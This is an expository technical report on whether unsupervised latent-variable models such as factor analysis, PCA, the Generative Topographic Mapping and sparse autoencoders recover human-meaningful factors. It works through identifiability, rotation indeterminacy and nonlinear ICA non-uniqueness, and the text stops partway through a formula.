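# Do Unsupervised Latent Axes Recover Human-Meaningful Factors?

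## Latent axes, factors and what counts as a match

A latent-variable model describes a set of measurements using a smaller number of unmeasured quantities, called latent variables, which are inferred from patterns in the measurements alone. Psychologists have fitted such models to test scores since the early twentieth century, biologists fit them to body measurements and gene activity, and AI researchers now fit them to the numbers inside neural networks. People tend to interpret the coordinates of the fitted model as causes, such as intelligence or body size, but this interpretation can be wrong even when the model fits the data well.

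If a model receives many measurements of each box in a set but no labels, will one of its axes be "length"? Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, retell a similar test that Armstrong published in 1967. Armstrong's fictional analyst, Tom Swift, takes 11 measurements of each of 63 metal boxes, including volume, weight and total surface area. All 11 follow from five basic quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift's analysis returns three axes, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. Armstrong took the result as a warning against factor analysis as a whole, but Preacher and MacCallum blame Swift's choices, beginning with his choice of technique.

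### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

The technique that Swift should have used, on their account, is factor analysis. Its usual starting point is Charles Spearman's proposal that scores on different mental tests correlate because they all depend on one unobserved general intelligence. Thurstone, in *Multiple Factor Analysis*, extended the idea in 1931 to any number of latent variables. In modern notation the model is

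x = Lz + e

Here x is the list of p measurements on one box, and z is the list of q latent variables for that box, with q smaller than p. L is a table of constants with p rows and q columns, the same for every box. Its entries, the loadings, give how strongly each measurement depends on each latent variable. The last term, e, is noise, with an independent value for each measurement. By convention, the latent variables have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated.

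Because the noise terms are independent, any correlation between two different measurements has to come through z. The covariance matrix of the measurements must equal LLᵀ + V, where V is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. When the measurements also have variance one, each loading is the correlation between a measurement and a latent variable, and the correlation between two measurements is the sum of the products of their loadings. In a model with one latent variable, if weight had a loading of 0.8 and surface area a loading of 0.5, the two would correlate at 0.4. Fitting the model means choosing loadings and noise variances that reproduce the observed correlations as closely as possible.

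Principal component analysis (PCA), which Swift actually used, starts from the same table of correlations but needs no hidden z and no noise term. It finds the weighted sum of the measurements that has the greatest variance (the squared weights must add to one), then the weighted sum with the greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The weights are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, and the variances are its eigenvalues. The textbook chapter *Exploratory Factor Analysis* explains that a principal component is a combination of the data, while the existence of the latent variables in factor analysis depends on accepting a fairly elaborate statistical model.

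If Swift's scales were unreliable, factor analysis would put the errors in weight into e, the term specific to that measurement. PCA has no such term, so the errors go into the components, which mix what the measurements share with what is specific to each. For this reason, Preacher and MacCallum distrust names given to components. They recommend PCA for compressing data and factor analysis for explaining correlations.

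Tipping and Bishop gave PCA a model of its own in 1999, and *A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024) describes it as the special case of factor analysis in which every measurement has the same noise variance. The paper also states that the latent variables in factor analysis usually have real meanings, and that this explains the method's popularity. That is a fair description of how people use factor analysis, but nothing in the equation guarantees that the latent variables will be meaningful. This is easy to miss because factor analysts call z itself "the factors". This report uses separate terms. A latent axis is one coordinate of the space of latent variables that a model has learned. A factor is a property that varies in the data and that people can name, such as the width of a box. The open question is how the axes relate to the factors.

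The linear equation cannot give a box's volume from its edge lengths, because volume is their product and the equation only computes weighted sums. A nonlinear model replaces Lz with a curved function of z and keeps the rest of the equation. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) places PCA, factor analysis and the nonlinear Generative Topographic Mapping in one family, motivated by the idea that a few latent variables drive the meaningful variability in the data. Neither a likelihood nor a share of variance measures whether that variability is meaningful.

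### Three claims about an axis

The statement that a model "found length" can mean any of three things. The information claim is that length can be calculated from all the latent coordinates together. The single-axis claim is that one axis varies with length and nothing else. The naming claim is that people who inspected that axis would call it length.

A pair of boxes' dimensions is enough to separate information from single axes. Let l and w be the length and width of a box, each rescaled to mean zero and variance one, and uncorrelated with each other. Suppose that a model learns the two axes

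a = (l + w)/√2 and b = (l − w)/√2

The two axes preserve length and width exactly, since (a + b)/√2 = l and (a − b)/√2 = w. Yet each axis has a correlation of 0.71 with length and, in absolute value, 0.71 with width, and moving along a changes both dimensions. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *DCI-ES* with an even mixture of this kind. The simplest linear predictor recovers every factor from the mixture perfectly, but the mixture still scores zero, the worst possible score, for keeping factors on separate axes.

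However, the linear predictor needs labels. Someone has to know the true lengths of some boxes to learn that a and b should be added with equal weight. The mixture is as useful as the unmixed version when such labels are available, but an analyst without them can only inspect the axes, and neither axis looks like length.

The same thing happens with real measurements. *Exploratory Factor Analysis* applies PCA to three test scores and six bodily measurements from each of 80 high-school students. The first component correlates in the same direction with all nine variables, at 0.47 to 0.55 with the test scores and 0.61 to 0.91 with the bodily measurements. The second correlates at 0.63 to 0.73 with the test scores and weakly, in the opposite direction, with the bodily measurements. The first component accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in the reasoning score and the second for 53 per cent.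 The two components are therefore closer to "more of everything" and "scores relative to size" than to separate axes for "test performance" and "body size".

The information claim is also weak, because a model can meet it merely by preserving information that was already in the data. Swift's 11 raw measurements already include length. A photograph of a box also contains the box's length, though extracting it from the pixels would take a powerful predictor. Eastwood and colleagues argue that the power a predictor needs should count as part of a representation's quality.

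The single-axis claim can hold when the naming claim fails. Swift's third axis had a loading of 0.95 for length. The only other loadings Armstrong reported for it were those of internal diagonal (0.88) and cross-sectional area (0.74), both partly functions of length. He left out loadings below 0.7, so the axis could also include a smaller admixture of something else. The axis was close to length, but Swift named it "shortness". In a clearer, hypothetical case, an axis might follow density exactly, but an analyst who had measured only weights and edges, and had never thought of dividing weight by volume, would have no word for it.

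A single name can also cover two separate factors. Swift's "intensity" axis had loadings of 0.96 for density and 0.92 for cost per pound, two properties that he considered independent. A convincing name is thus weak evidence that an axis follows a single factor. Naming axes is an old practice. Thurstone analysed a table of correlations between the interests of 18 professions, found that four latent variables would account for it, and identified them as interest in science, language, people and business. Engineering had a high loading on science and a rather low one on language, and law the reverse. The names are sensible, but he chose them after the fit by looking at which professions had high loadings, and the table had no column for "interest in science" to check them against.

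Whether the single-axis claim holds also depends on the list of factors. The axes a and b above fail to match length and width. If the factors are instead "overall size" and "elongation", defined as the sum and the difference of the two dimensions, the same axes match perfectly. Biologists often want factors like these. In 1960, Jolicoeur and Mosimann applied PCA to the shells of 48 painted turtles. The adeverse data page, *Morphological Study of the Painted Turtle*, lists the measurements as length, width and height, but the title it gives for the 1960 article refers to "size and shape variation". Size combines all three measurements and is still a meaningful way to describe how turtles differ. Anyone claiming recovery therefore has to state the factors, preferably before anybody has seen the axes.

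### Differences that do no harm

From here on, recovery means that each factor has one latent axis that matches it. A match always allows four kinds of difference between the axis and the factor.

Most obviously, the order of the axes doesn't matter. If length is the third axis and width the first, that numbering carries no information about the boxes. Direction doesn't matter either. If v is an eigenvector of a matrix, so is −v, so a PCA program may return an axis on which long boxes score high or one on which they score low, and anyone can flip it afterwards. Swift's "shortness" would have been a fair name for the flipped axis. Scale is just a choice of units, such as millimetres or inches.

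The fourth is monotone stretching. An axis might follow the logarithm of length, or its square. Since lengths are positive, both functions keep the boxes in order from shortest to longest, and anyone who knows the function can invert it to recover the length.

Eastwood and colleagues state two versions of this formally. Here z denotes the true factors and c the learned axes, equal in number. In the strict version, with all factors and axes rescaled to variance one, c = Pz, where P is a matrix with a single entry of 1 or −1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so it can only reorder the factors and flip their signs. In the looser version, each axis is an invertible function of one factor, c_j = h_j(z_π(j)), where π is a reordering and each h_j maps one number to one number. For continuous functions on an interval, invertible means always rising or always falling, which is the monotone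 stretching just described.

All four are harmless because none of them brings a second factor into an axis, so an analyst who varies one coordinate still varies one factor. Rotation is not on the list because turning two axes mixes the factors they follow, even though factor analysis leaves the axes free to rotate without any loss of fit. For example, a and b are length and width turned by 45 degrees, with one direction flipped.

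Stretching an axis doesn't change which factor it represents, but it does affect some uses of the axis. If an axis is logarithmic in length, equal steps along it correspond to equal ratios of length, not equal differences in centimetres. An ordinary correlation coefficient will also understate the match between the axis and length, because it measures straight-line agreement.

### Activations as measurements

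A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. A language model can use information about a sentence's tense or mood only if its activations contain that information. When we look for axes, the activation is x, the sentence is the box, and each number in the activation is one measurement of the sentence. These measurements are unlabeled, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single dimension of an activation can have many meanings.

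Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, can look for a factor with a probe, a small predictor trained on labelled examples to read the factor off the activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts as one limit of probes. Someone has to think of a concept and label examples of it first, so probes are little help in finding concepts that a network represents but nobody thought to look for. This limit has led to interest in methods that take unlabelled activations and return axes for people to inspect. One such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

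As with boxes, some of the three claims can hold here while others fail. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and passed them through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Simple predictors could recover all four properties almost perfectly from the coordinates that SAEs produced. Most coordinates responded to only one property, but each property was spread over many coordinates, and predictors generally needed about ten of them before their accuracy levelled off. These SAEs mostly divided one factor among several axes, whereas the even mixture of length and width puts two factors on one axis. Probes trained with labels matched the properties better than the SAEs did unless two properties almost always occurred together in the training data. Mueller and colleagues recommend such probes to anyone who already knows which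 concepts to look for.

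## Fitting a Generative Topographic Mapping and reading its map

The Generative Topographic Mapping (GTM) is a nonlinear relative of factor analysis that describes many measurements by a position on a curved sheet. Bishop, Svensén and Williams (1996), in *GTM*, proposed it as a replacement for the Self-Organizing Map, which Kohonen published in 1982 to lay out high-dimensional data on a flat grid. People use both methods mainly to plot data points on a two-dimensional map and look for groups and trends. The inventors tested GTM for this purpose, which is a different goal from recovering factors. Still, GTM is a good model for studying recovery, because every step from the latent axes to the predicted measurements is an explicit formula.

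### From a grid to a cloud of data

In the GTM literature, x is a position in the latent space and t is a list of D measurements, so x here means what z meant in factor analysis. For Tom Swift's metal boxes, D would be 11.

The analyst first lays out a regular grid of K positions, or nodes, usually on a square. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 nodes. Each node has the same probability, 1/K, of being the source of any data point. A smooth function then sends each position to a place in the data space:

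y(x;W) = Wφ(x)

The M basis functions are fixed formulas that each compute one number from the position x, and φ(x) is the list of those numbers. W is a table of weights with D rows and M columns. For the boxes, y(x;W) would be the 11 measurements the model predicts for a box at position x, each a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(x).

In his doctoral thesis, Svensén (1998), in *GTM*, uses Gaussian bumps for most of the basis functions:

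φ_m(x) = exp(−‖x − μ_m‖² / 2σ²)

A bump equals 1 at its centre μ_m and falls towards 0 with distance, and the width σ sets how fast it falls. The remaining basis functions are the latent coordinates and a constant. Without the bumps, every prediction would be linear in x, and the sheet would be a flat plane as in PCA. The bumps bend the plane, so a measurement such as volume can rise faster at one end of an axis than at the other.

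Real boxes don't lie exactly on the sheet, so the model adds noise. The probability density of the measurements t from position x is

p(t | x, W, β) = (β/2π)^(D/2) exp(−(β/2)‖t − y(x;W)‖²)

where β is the noise precision, which is one divided by the noise variance. All measurements share this variance, as they do in the probabilistic version of PCA. Averaging over the nodes gives the density of a data point whose position nobody knows:

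p(t | W, β) = (1/K) Σ_k p(t | x_k, W, β)

GTM models the data as a mixture of K round Gaussians, one for each node. Bishop and colleagues call it a constrained mixture because the centres all depend on W, so they cannot move freely as they would in an ordinary mixture. The mapping y is smooth, so neighbouring nodes have neighbouring centres, and "topographic" refers to this ordering.

The log-likelihood of N data points is

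ℓ(W, β) = Σ_n ln[(1/K) Σ_k p(t_n | x_k, W, β)]

and fitting the model means finding the W and β that make it as large as possible. No factor appears in this formula, and quite different latent spaces can reach the same value.

### The two steps of the EM algorithm

If the analyst knew which node each data point came from, fitting the sheet would be ordinary regression. Since this is unknown, GTM uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating each point's node from the current sheet and refitting the sheet to those estimates.

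The E-step computes the responsibility r_kn, which is the probability, under the current sheet, that data point n came from node k:

r_kn = exp(−(β/2)‖t_n − y(x_k;W)‖²) / Σ_j exp(−(β/2)‖t_n − y(x_j;W)‖²)

Suppose a map with a single axis has nodes at −1, 0 and 1, the squared distances from one data point to their centres are 1, 4 and 9, and β is 1. The exponentials are e^(−0.5) = 0.607, e^(−2) = 0.135 and e^(−4.5) = 0.011, which sum to 0.753. Dividing each by the sum gives responsibilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The data point appears on the map at the posterior mean, which is the average of the node positions weighted by responsibility, here about −0.79. If β were 4, the same distances would give the nearest node a responsibility above 0.99, and the point would sit almost exactly at −1.

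The M-step then finds new weights by solving

ΦᵀGΦWᵀ = ΦᵀRT

Φ holds the values of the M basis functions at the K nodes, R holds the responsibilities, and T is the data table with one row per data point. G is a diagonal matrix of each node's total responsibility, Σ_n r_kn. The equation describes a weighted regression. Each node's target is the average of all the data points, weighted by the node's responsibility for them. The M-step fits the sheet as closely to these targets as its smoothness allows, giving more weight to nodes with a larger total responsibility. In the example, the data point has more than four times as much influence on the centre of the node at −1 as on the centre of the node at 0.

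With the new weights in place, the M-step updates the noise:

1/β = (1/ND) Σ_n Σ_k r_kn ‖t_n − y(x_k;W)‖²

The new variance is the average squared distance per measurement between data points and centres, again weighted by responsibility. Then the E-step runs again. Since the predictions are weighted sums of fixed basis functions, each M-step only requires solving one set of linear equations. Bishop and colleagues report that a few tens of rounds are usually enough. EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum even when a higher one exists.

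A data point's responsibilities usually start out spread over much of the map and shrink to a small patch as the fit improves. Sometimes they split into two patches because the sheet bends back on itself, which puts the centres of two distant nodes near the same data point. The posterior mean is then misleading. For example, a point with half its responsibility at −1 and half at 1 is plotted at 0, where it has none. Svensén therefore suggests also plotting the most probable node, because a long gap between that node and the mean is a sign of a split.

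### What the settings do to the axes

The number of nodes sets the resolution of the map. Adding nodes doesn't add weights to fit, so the grid can be as fine as computing time allows. On 59 simulated points along a curved line, Svensén got a log-likelihood of −58.9 with 10 nodes and −41.0 with 30.

Adding axes is much harder. At 20 nodes per axis, two axes need 400 nodes and three need 8,000. Five axes, one for each basic quantity behind Swift's boxes, would need 3.2 million. Svensén puts the practical limit at three axes, or possibly four. A GTM map of the boxes would therefore have fewer axes than factors, so some factors would have to share an axis or be left out.

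The grid also affects the scale of an axis. All nodes are equally probable, so the likelihood favours sheets that spread the data evenly over the square. With one axis, a flexible sheet and little noise, an axis that follows length will actually follow the rank of each box's length, so a box longer than 90 per cent of the others will sit about nine-tenths of the way along. This monotone stretching does no harm. With two axes, spreading the data evenly can cause more trouble, because a cloud of data with a round outline or a gap in the middle doesn't fill a square, and the sheet has to warp to cover it. Svensén says GTM suits moderately curved, roughly rectangular data. He also mentions that Pajunen and Karhunen used GTM in 1997 to separate nonlinearly mixed sources, a task much closer to recovery, but their method assumes that the analyst already knows each source's probability distribution.

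The number and width of the bumps control how stiff the sheet is. Broad bumps overlap heavily, so nearby nodes get similar predictions and the sheet bends little. At the extreme, the map is close to the PCA plane. Narrower or more numerous bumps allow sharper bends, which can improve the fit but ruin the axes. Svensén showed this by fitting two GTMs to 1,000 points from two elongated clouds in two dimensions. One had a 5-by-5 grid of bumps and no weight penalty, and the other had a 2-by-2 grid and a small penalty. The flexible sheet curled up and folded, while the stiff one did neither. Moving steadily along an axis of a folded sheet can make a measurement rise and then fall, in which case the axis isn't a monotone match for that measurement. Yet the flexible model had the better log-likelihood on 1,000 fresh points, −2,087 against −2,358, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the folds,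 and choosing the model by likelihood would have given the worse axes.

The weight penalty adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix on the left of the M-step equation:

(ΦᵀGΦ + λI)Wᵀ = ΦᵀRT

Penalising large weights limits the extent of the sheet and how far it can bend towards noise. Svensén illustrated the trade-off with data from a curved surface whose true noise precision was 25. A flexible model with no penalty gave a precision of 40.9, which means its sheet had bent to follow some of the noise. A stiff model with a heavy penalty gave 10.1 because it treated some of the real curvature as noise. A model with intermediate flexibility and penalty gave 18.3.

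Choosing these settings automatically is difficult because different criteria can favour different values. Over 20 simulated data sets from that surface, cross-validation, which scores each fit on data held back from it, favoured a bump width of 0.25 on average. The likelihood of a separate test set favoured a width of 1, and an approximate Bayesian score favoured 4. None of these criteria measures whether the two map axes follow the two coordinates that generated the surface.

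EM also needs a starting sheet. Svensén considers random weights but says that starting from PCA is often better. To do this, the analyst sets the bumps' weights to zero or nearly zero and chooses the linear weights so that the latent axes lie along the first principal components. Each axis of the map therefore begins as a principal component, with whatever mixture of factors it contains. For the 80 students with test scores and body measurements, the first axis would begin as "more of everything". The start also determines which of several equally good maps EM reaches, since a square map fits exactly as well after a quarter turn or a flip.

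In one of Svensén's toy examples, the result depended on how the model was initialized. He generated 400 points from two coordinates, one with a curved effect and the other with a straight one, and fitted a variant of GTM in which one latent axis can bend and the other must stay straight. He arranged the data so that initializing with PCA paired the bendable axis with the curved coordinate, and the model captured the curve. When he swapped the initial pairing, the model captured only linear structure.

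Svensén also mapped 200 rock crabs of two species, using five body measurements of each crab. All five increase with the crab's size, so size would have dominated the map. He already knew about this factor and removed it before fitting by rescaling each crab's measurements to the same mean. He warned that this might also remove a real difference between males and females.

### Equal steps on the map are unequal steps in the data

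A reader of the finished map sees distances on the square, and these can differ a good deal from distances between the data points themselves. The link between the two is the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that gives the rate at which each predicted measurement changes as each latent coordinate moves. A tiny square on the map corresponds to a tiny parallelogram on the sheet. Svensén calls the ratio of their areas the magnification factor:

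magnification = √det(JJᵀ)

With two axes, this equals the product of the two derivative vectors' lengths when the vectors are at right angles, and is less otherwise.

Svensén's simplest example has 400 points in three dimensions. The first two measurements are coordinates u and v on a regular grid, and the third is tanh(6u), which is almost flat except for a steep rise around u = 0. Each measurement has a little noise. In the middle of the rise, a small step in u changes the measurements at the rates (1, 0, 6), and a small step in v changes them at the rates (0, 1, 0). These vectors have lengths √37 and 1, so the magnification is about 6.1. Near the edges, where the third measurement is flat, the magnification is close to 1, so equal steps in u cover about six times as much distance on the slope as on the flat parts. The magnification factors he computed from the fitted GTM largely agreed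 with this pattern.

Uneven steps affect how groups are read off a map, though they do not harm recovery. The sheet has few nodes in an empty region of the data, so two groups separated by a wide gap can appear side by side on the map. Shading the map by magnification shows the gap as a band of high stretch.

Area alone doesn't show whether the map is stretched strongly in one direction, since a 2-by-2 rectangle and a 1-by-4 rectangle have the same area. The eigenvectors of JJᵀ give the perpendicular directions on the map along which stretch is greatest and least, and the square roots of the eigenvalues give the amount of stretch in each. These directions need not line up with the axes. If the greatest stretch runs diagonally, the data changes fastest when both latent coordinates change together.

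### The oil-pipeline test

The main demonstration of GTM used simulated measurements from a pipe carrying oil, water and gas. Six pairs of gamma-ray beams cross the pipe, and how much the beams weaken shows how far each pair travelled through oil and through water, giving 12 measurements. The fluids flow as an even mixture, in concentric rings, or in flat layers. Bishop and colleagues drew 1,000 points with equal probability from the three flow types and fitted a two-dimensional map without using the type labels. They plotted the posterior mean of each point, with a different symbol for each type.

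The test, as Svensén describes it, used a 20-by-20 grid of nodes and a 9-by-9 grid of bumps, and ran 40 rounds of EM from a PCA start. Each bump was twice as wide as the spacing between bumps. The fitted map placed the flow types further apart than the PCA plane had, and it split the layered flows into several clusters. They split because a vertical beam can switch abruptly from passing through oil to passing through water as the fluid levels change, which puts the layered flows on several separate surfaces in the data space.

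These data could also have been used to test whether the map's axes recover known factors. Within any one flow type, only the oil and water fractions vary independently, because gas makes up the rest, and the simulation used known values of both. However, both accounts judge the map by how the flow types separate, and neither compares an axis with the oil or water fraction. Their results support the claim that the map carries information about flow type, but not the claim that a single axis tracks either fraction.

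A map that separates the flow types can't also have the oil and water fractions as its two axes. GTM predicts one list of measurements for each position. With those axes, an evenly mixed flow and a ringed flow with the same fractions would share a position, so the map couldn't separate them. Svensén suggests a mixture of several GTMs for data like these. With a separate map for each flow type, the two axes could match the fractions, though the fit wouldn't guarantee it.

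The comparison with the Self-Organizing Map on the same data was also made by eye. Bishop and colleagues report that GTM took 644 seconds for 25 passes through the data, while two versions of the older method took 1,116 and 355 seconds. GTM's firmer advantage is that it maximises a likelihood, whereas Erwin and colleagues proved in 1992 that no such objective can exist for the Self-Organizing Map. But Svensén concedes that the two methods usually give very similar pictures, and that outside toy examples it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to tell which picture is good.

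### An invertible successor and a guided one

GTM has a formula for going from the map to the data but none for going back, so it infers a data point's position from the responsibilities. *NFMap* (Gaspar, October 2026) replaces the bumps with a normalizing flow, a neural network whose output determines its input exactly. The network turns d input numbers into d output numbers. Two of the outputs are the position on the map, and a penalty keeps the other d − 2 small. As in GTM, the map has a fixed grid of equally probable nodes. NFMap also adds terms to the objective that pull neighbouring data points together on the map and push others apart. Without the pull, its maps preserved neighbourhoods poorly. Any difference from GTM therefore reflects these added terms as well as the invertible network.

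Gaspar compared NFMap with GTM and with t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods that arrange points mainly by keeping neighbours together. One test surface was the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. A good map should unroll it. To score this, Gaspar estimated the distance between each pair of points along the surface, by hopping between near neighbours, and computed its correlation with the distance between the same two points on the map. The scores are averages over three runs with 600 points each:

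| Surface | GTM | NFMap | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| S-curve | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Severed sphere | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GTM did badly on the Swiss roll, but the comparison was uneven. Gaspar ran GTM with a single configuration of 100 nodes and 36 bumps, but chose NFMap's result from 28 combinations of settings and also tuned t-SNE and UMAP. Bump width mattered a lot in Svensén's experiments, so the score of 0.26 may understate what GTM can do. The untuned GTM beat NFMap on a similar score on three of five chemical data sets, although the NFMap settings reported there were a compromise between preserving distances and preserving neighbourhoods.

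More importantly for recovery, the score compares distances, not axes. Rotating a map by 45 degrees changes none of its distances, so a map of the Swiss roll could score a perfect 1 even if both of its axes mixed position along the roll with position across it, just as a and b mixed the length and width of a box. The score can also penalise a map whose axes are right. If the surface is much longer than it is wide and the map squeezes it into a square, the correlation drops even when each axis follows exactly one coordinate of the surface. Checking whether the axes match the factors requires a score that compares them directly.

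*Expert-Guided Generative Topographical Modeling with Visual to Parametric Interaction* (2016) responds to GTM's dependence on its settings by letting a person steer the model. It motivates the method by describing GTM as hard to fit and sensitive to slight changes in the model. Svensén's folded sheet and swapped start are concrete cases of the same weakness. Users work with the GTM map on screen and the software adjusts the model's parameters in response, so they can look at the data from several GTM perspectives. The paper demonstrates the method on a text-mining problem. Steering is sensible for exploring documents, since the user may know things about the texts that the measurements leave out. But if a user has steered the map towards an arrangement that makes sense to them, finding a familiar factor along one of its axes is no longer evidence that the unlabelled data would have put it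 there.

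## Why a good fit can leave the axes undetermined

Svensén's folded sheet had a better likelihood than the flat one. Even a perfect fit can leave the axes undetermined, because another model with quite different axes may predict exactly the same data. A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small example of a model that isn't identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1 and σ = 2 as for μ = 2 and σ = 4. Even a million tosses, which would give a close estimate of the ratio, could not determine the mean.

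A model's latent axes are identifiable if the distribution of the data determines them up to order, direction, scale and monotone stretching. This definition is looser than exact uniqueness because none of these differences changes which factor an axis represents.

### Every rotation of a Gaussian model fits equally well

Take the factor analysis model x = Lz + e, and let R be any rotation matrix, so that RRᵀ is the identity. Then

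Lz = (LR)(Rᵀz)

The right-hand side is a factor analysis with new loadings LR and new latent variables Rᵀz. It predicts the same measurements for every box and the same covariance matrix, because (LR)(LR)ᵀ = LLᵀ. The new latent variables are still uncorrelated with variance one. If the old ones were Gaussian, the new ones have exactly the same distribution, because the density of such a Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation does not change.

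Suppose one gauge has a loading of 0.8 on length and 0 on width, and a second has a loading of 0 on length and 0.8 on width. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to (0.57, −0.57) and (0.57, 0.57). In both versions, the latent variables account for 64 per cent of each gauge's variance, and the two gauges are uncorrelated. The axes are length and width in the first version and equal mixtures of the two in the second, but no data could favour the first version over the second.

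Counting equations and unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n measurements, n latent variables and no noise, the covariance matrix gives n(n + 1)/2 equations for the n² entries of L. For n = 2, that makes three equations for four unknowns, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined. For n = 5, ten numbers are undetermined. PCA returns definite axes only because it adds the rule that axes are chosen in order of greatest variance, and that rule has no inherent connection to the factors.

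### When zeros in the loadings settle the axes

Thurstone looked for axes on which many loadings are zero, on the assumption that some tests make no use of some abilities. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, state when this works, and Reiersol proved the results in a companion paper. Their model is Gaussian and lets the latent variables correlate, so an analyst can replace L with LM for any invertible matrix M, not only a rotation. Without an assumption about zeros, the loadings are never identifiable. The noise variances are easier. With G measurements, the data generally settle them if the number of latent variables is below

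(2G + 1 − √(8G + 1))/2

For 11 measurements, as in Tom Swift's study, this comes to about 6.8.

An analyst who knows which loadings are zero needs at least p − 1 zeros for each of the p latent variables to determine the axes, and the rows containing those zeros must differ enough from one another. If the analyst doesn't know which loadings are zero, p − 1 zeros per variable are never enough. With two latent variables, for instance, one zero each doesn't determine the axes, because a change of axes can give any measurement a zero loading.

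For two latent variables, Reiersol's full condition can be shown on a plot where each measurement is a point whose coordinates are its two loadings. Gauges that depend only on length lie on one line through the origin, and gauges that depend only on width lie on another. Changing the axes turns and skews the plot, but points that shared a line through the origin still share one. The condition amounts to requiring that exactly two such lines hold two or more measurements each. Two length gauges, two width gauges and a few gauges that mix length and width in different proportions would satisfy it. If two of the mixed gauges had the same proportion, a third line would hold two measurements, and the analyst couldn't tell which two of the three lines were the axes.

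The assumption is partly testable, because the data can show whether such lines exist, but the idea that they mark the real factors has to come from knowledge of the subject. Koopmans and Reiersol warn against choosing a model just because it would make the quantities of interest identifiable.

### Independent axes can always be built

In a linear model, the axes also can't be rotated freely if the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian. GTM spreads its latent points uniformly over a square, so its two coordinates meet this condition. Its axes are still undetermined, because a curved mapping allows far more changes of coordinates than rotations.

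Darmois had supplied the reason by 1952, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. Take any two measurements x₁ and x₂, and define

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

If x₁ is length and x₂ is weight, g is a box's weight percentile among boxes of the same length. At every length, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so g is independent of length. Length and g together also determine the weight, so they are two independent axes that describe the data completely. Weight and a box's length percentile among boxes of the same weight are another such pair. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, because any measurement can be treated as an independent component.

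The construction can also start from a combination of measurements. Suppose a box's length l and width w are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first axis is the box's percentile for l + w among all boxes, and the second is its percentile for l among boxes with the same l + w. A box with l = 0.4 and w = 0.1 then has coordinates (0.125, 0.8), and one with l = 0.1 and w = 0.4 has coordinates (0.125, 0.2). The new axes are independent and uniform, like l and w, but each depends on both length and width.

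Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the point in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999). They showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mapping, and how to construct families of them. The result applies when each data point is drawn independently from the same distribution, as with a set of boxes, but does not necessarily apply to time series.

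Independent coordinates are so easy to construct that finding some is very weak evidence of having found the factors. This weakens an earlier argument for treating map coordinates as sources. *Self-Organizing Maps for Independent Component Analysis* (1997) argued that a rectangular Self-Organizing Map approximately performs a nonlinear version of independent component analysis, because the data end up spread about evenly over the map. An even spread does make the coordinates independent, but they still may not be the sources.

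### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for researchers who hoped that neural networks would put each factor of an image on its own axis. Let z₁, …, z_d be independent latent variables with a probability density, where d is at least 2. The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f map the latent space to itself in such a way that

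- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- at almost every point, every coordinate of f(z) changes when any coordinate of z changes.

The proof builds f from reversible steps. The first step replaces each latent variable with its percentile, which makes all of them uniform. The second converts each percentile to the value with that percentile in a standard Gaussian. The latent variables are now independent Gaussians, so the old rotation problem applies, and an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation, possibly with a flip) with no zero entries mixes them all without changing their distribution. Reversing the first two steps then restores the original distribution. The other steps act on one variable at a time, so all the mixing comes from A. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different f.

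For two uniform latent variables and a 45-degree mixture like a and b, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale. The mixture turns this into (0.91, 0.91), which is (0.82, 0.82) on the uniform scale. Over the whole square, the absolute correlation between each new coordinate and each old one is 0.69.

For any model that turns z into data, a second model can start from f(z), undo f and then proceed exactly like the first. The two models produce the same distribution of data, but axes that match the coordinates of z mix those of f(z). Either set of coordinates could be the true factors, and no one can tell which from the data alone, so any method that succeeds in one case fails in the other.

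Many neural networks leave the axes undetermined, just as factor analysis does. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes data into a distribution over latent variables and decodes samples from it, usually has Gaussian latent variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this reintroduces the original rotation problem in addition to the nonlinear one. If the decoder begins by taking weighted sums of the latent variables, changing those weights can cancel out any rotation.

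### Twisting GTM's square

For a map with a uniform square of latent positions, the freedom is easier to picture as a twist. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe the construction and credit it to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. Let the square run from 0 to 1 in each direction, with centre c = (0.5, 0.5), and let r be the distance of a point u from the centre. The twist is

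T(u) = c + R(r)(u − c)

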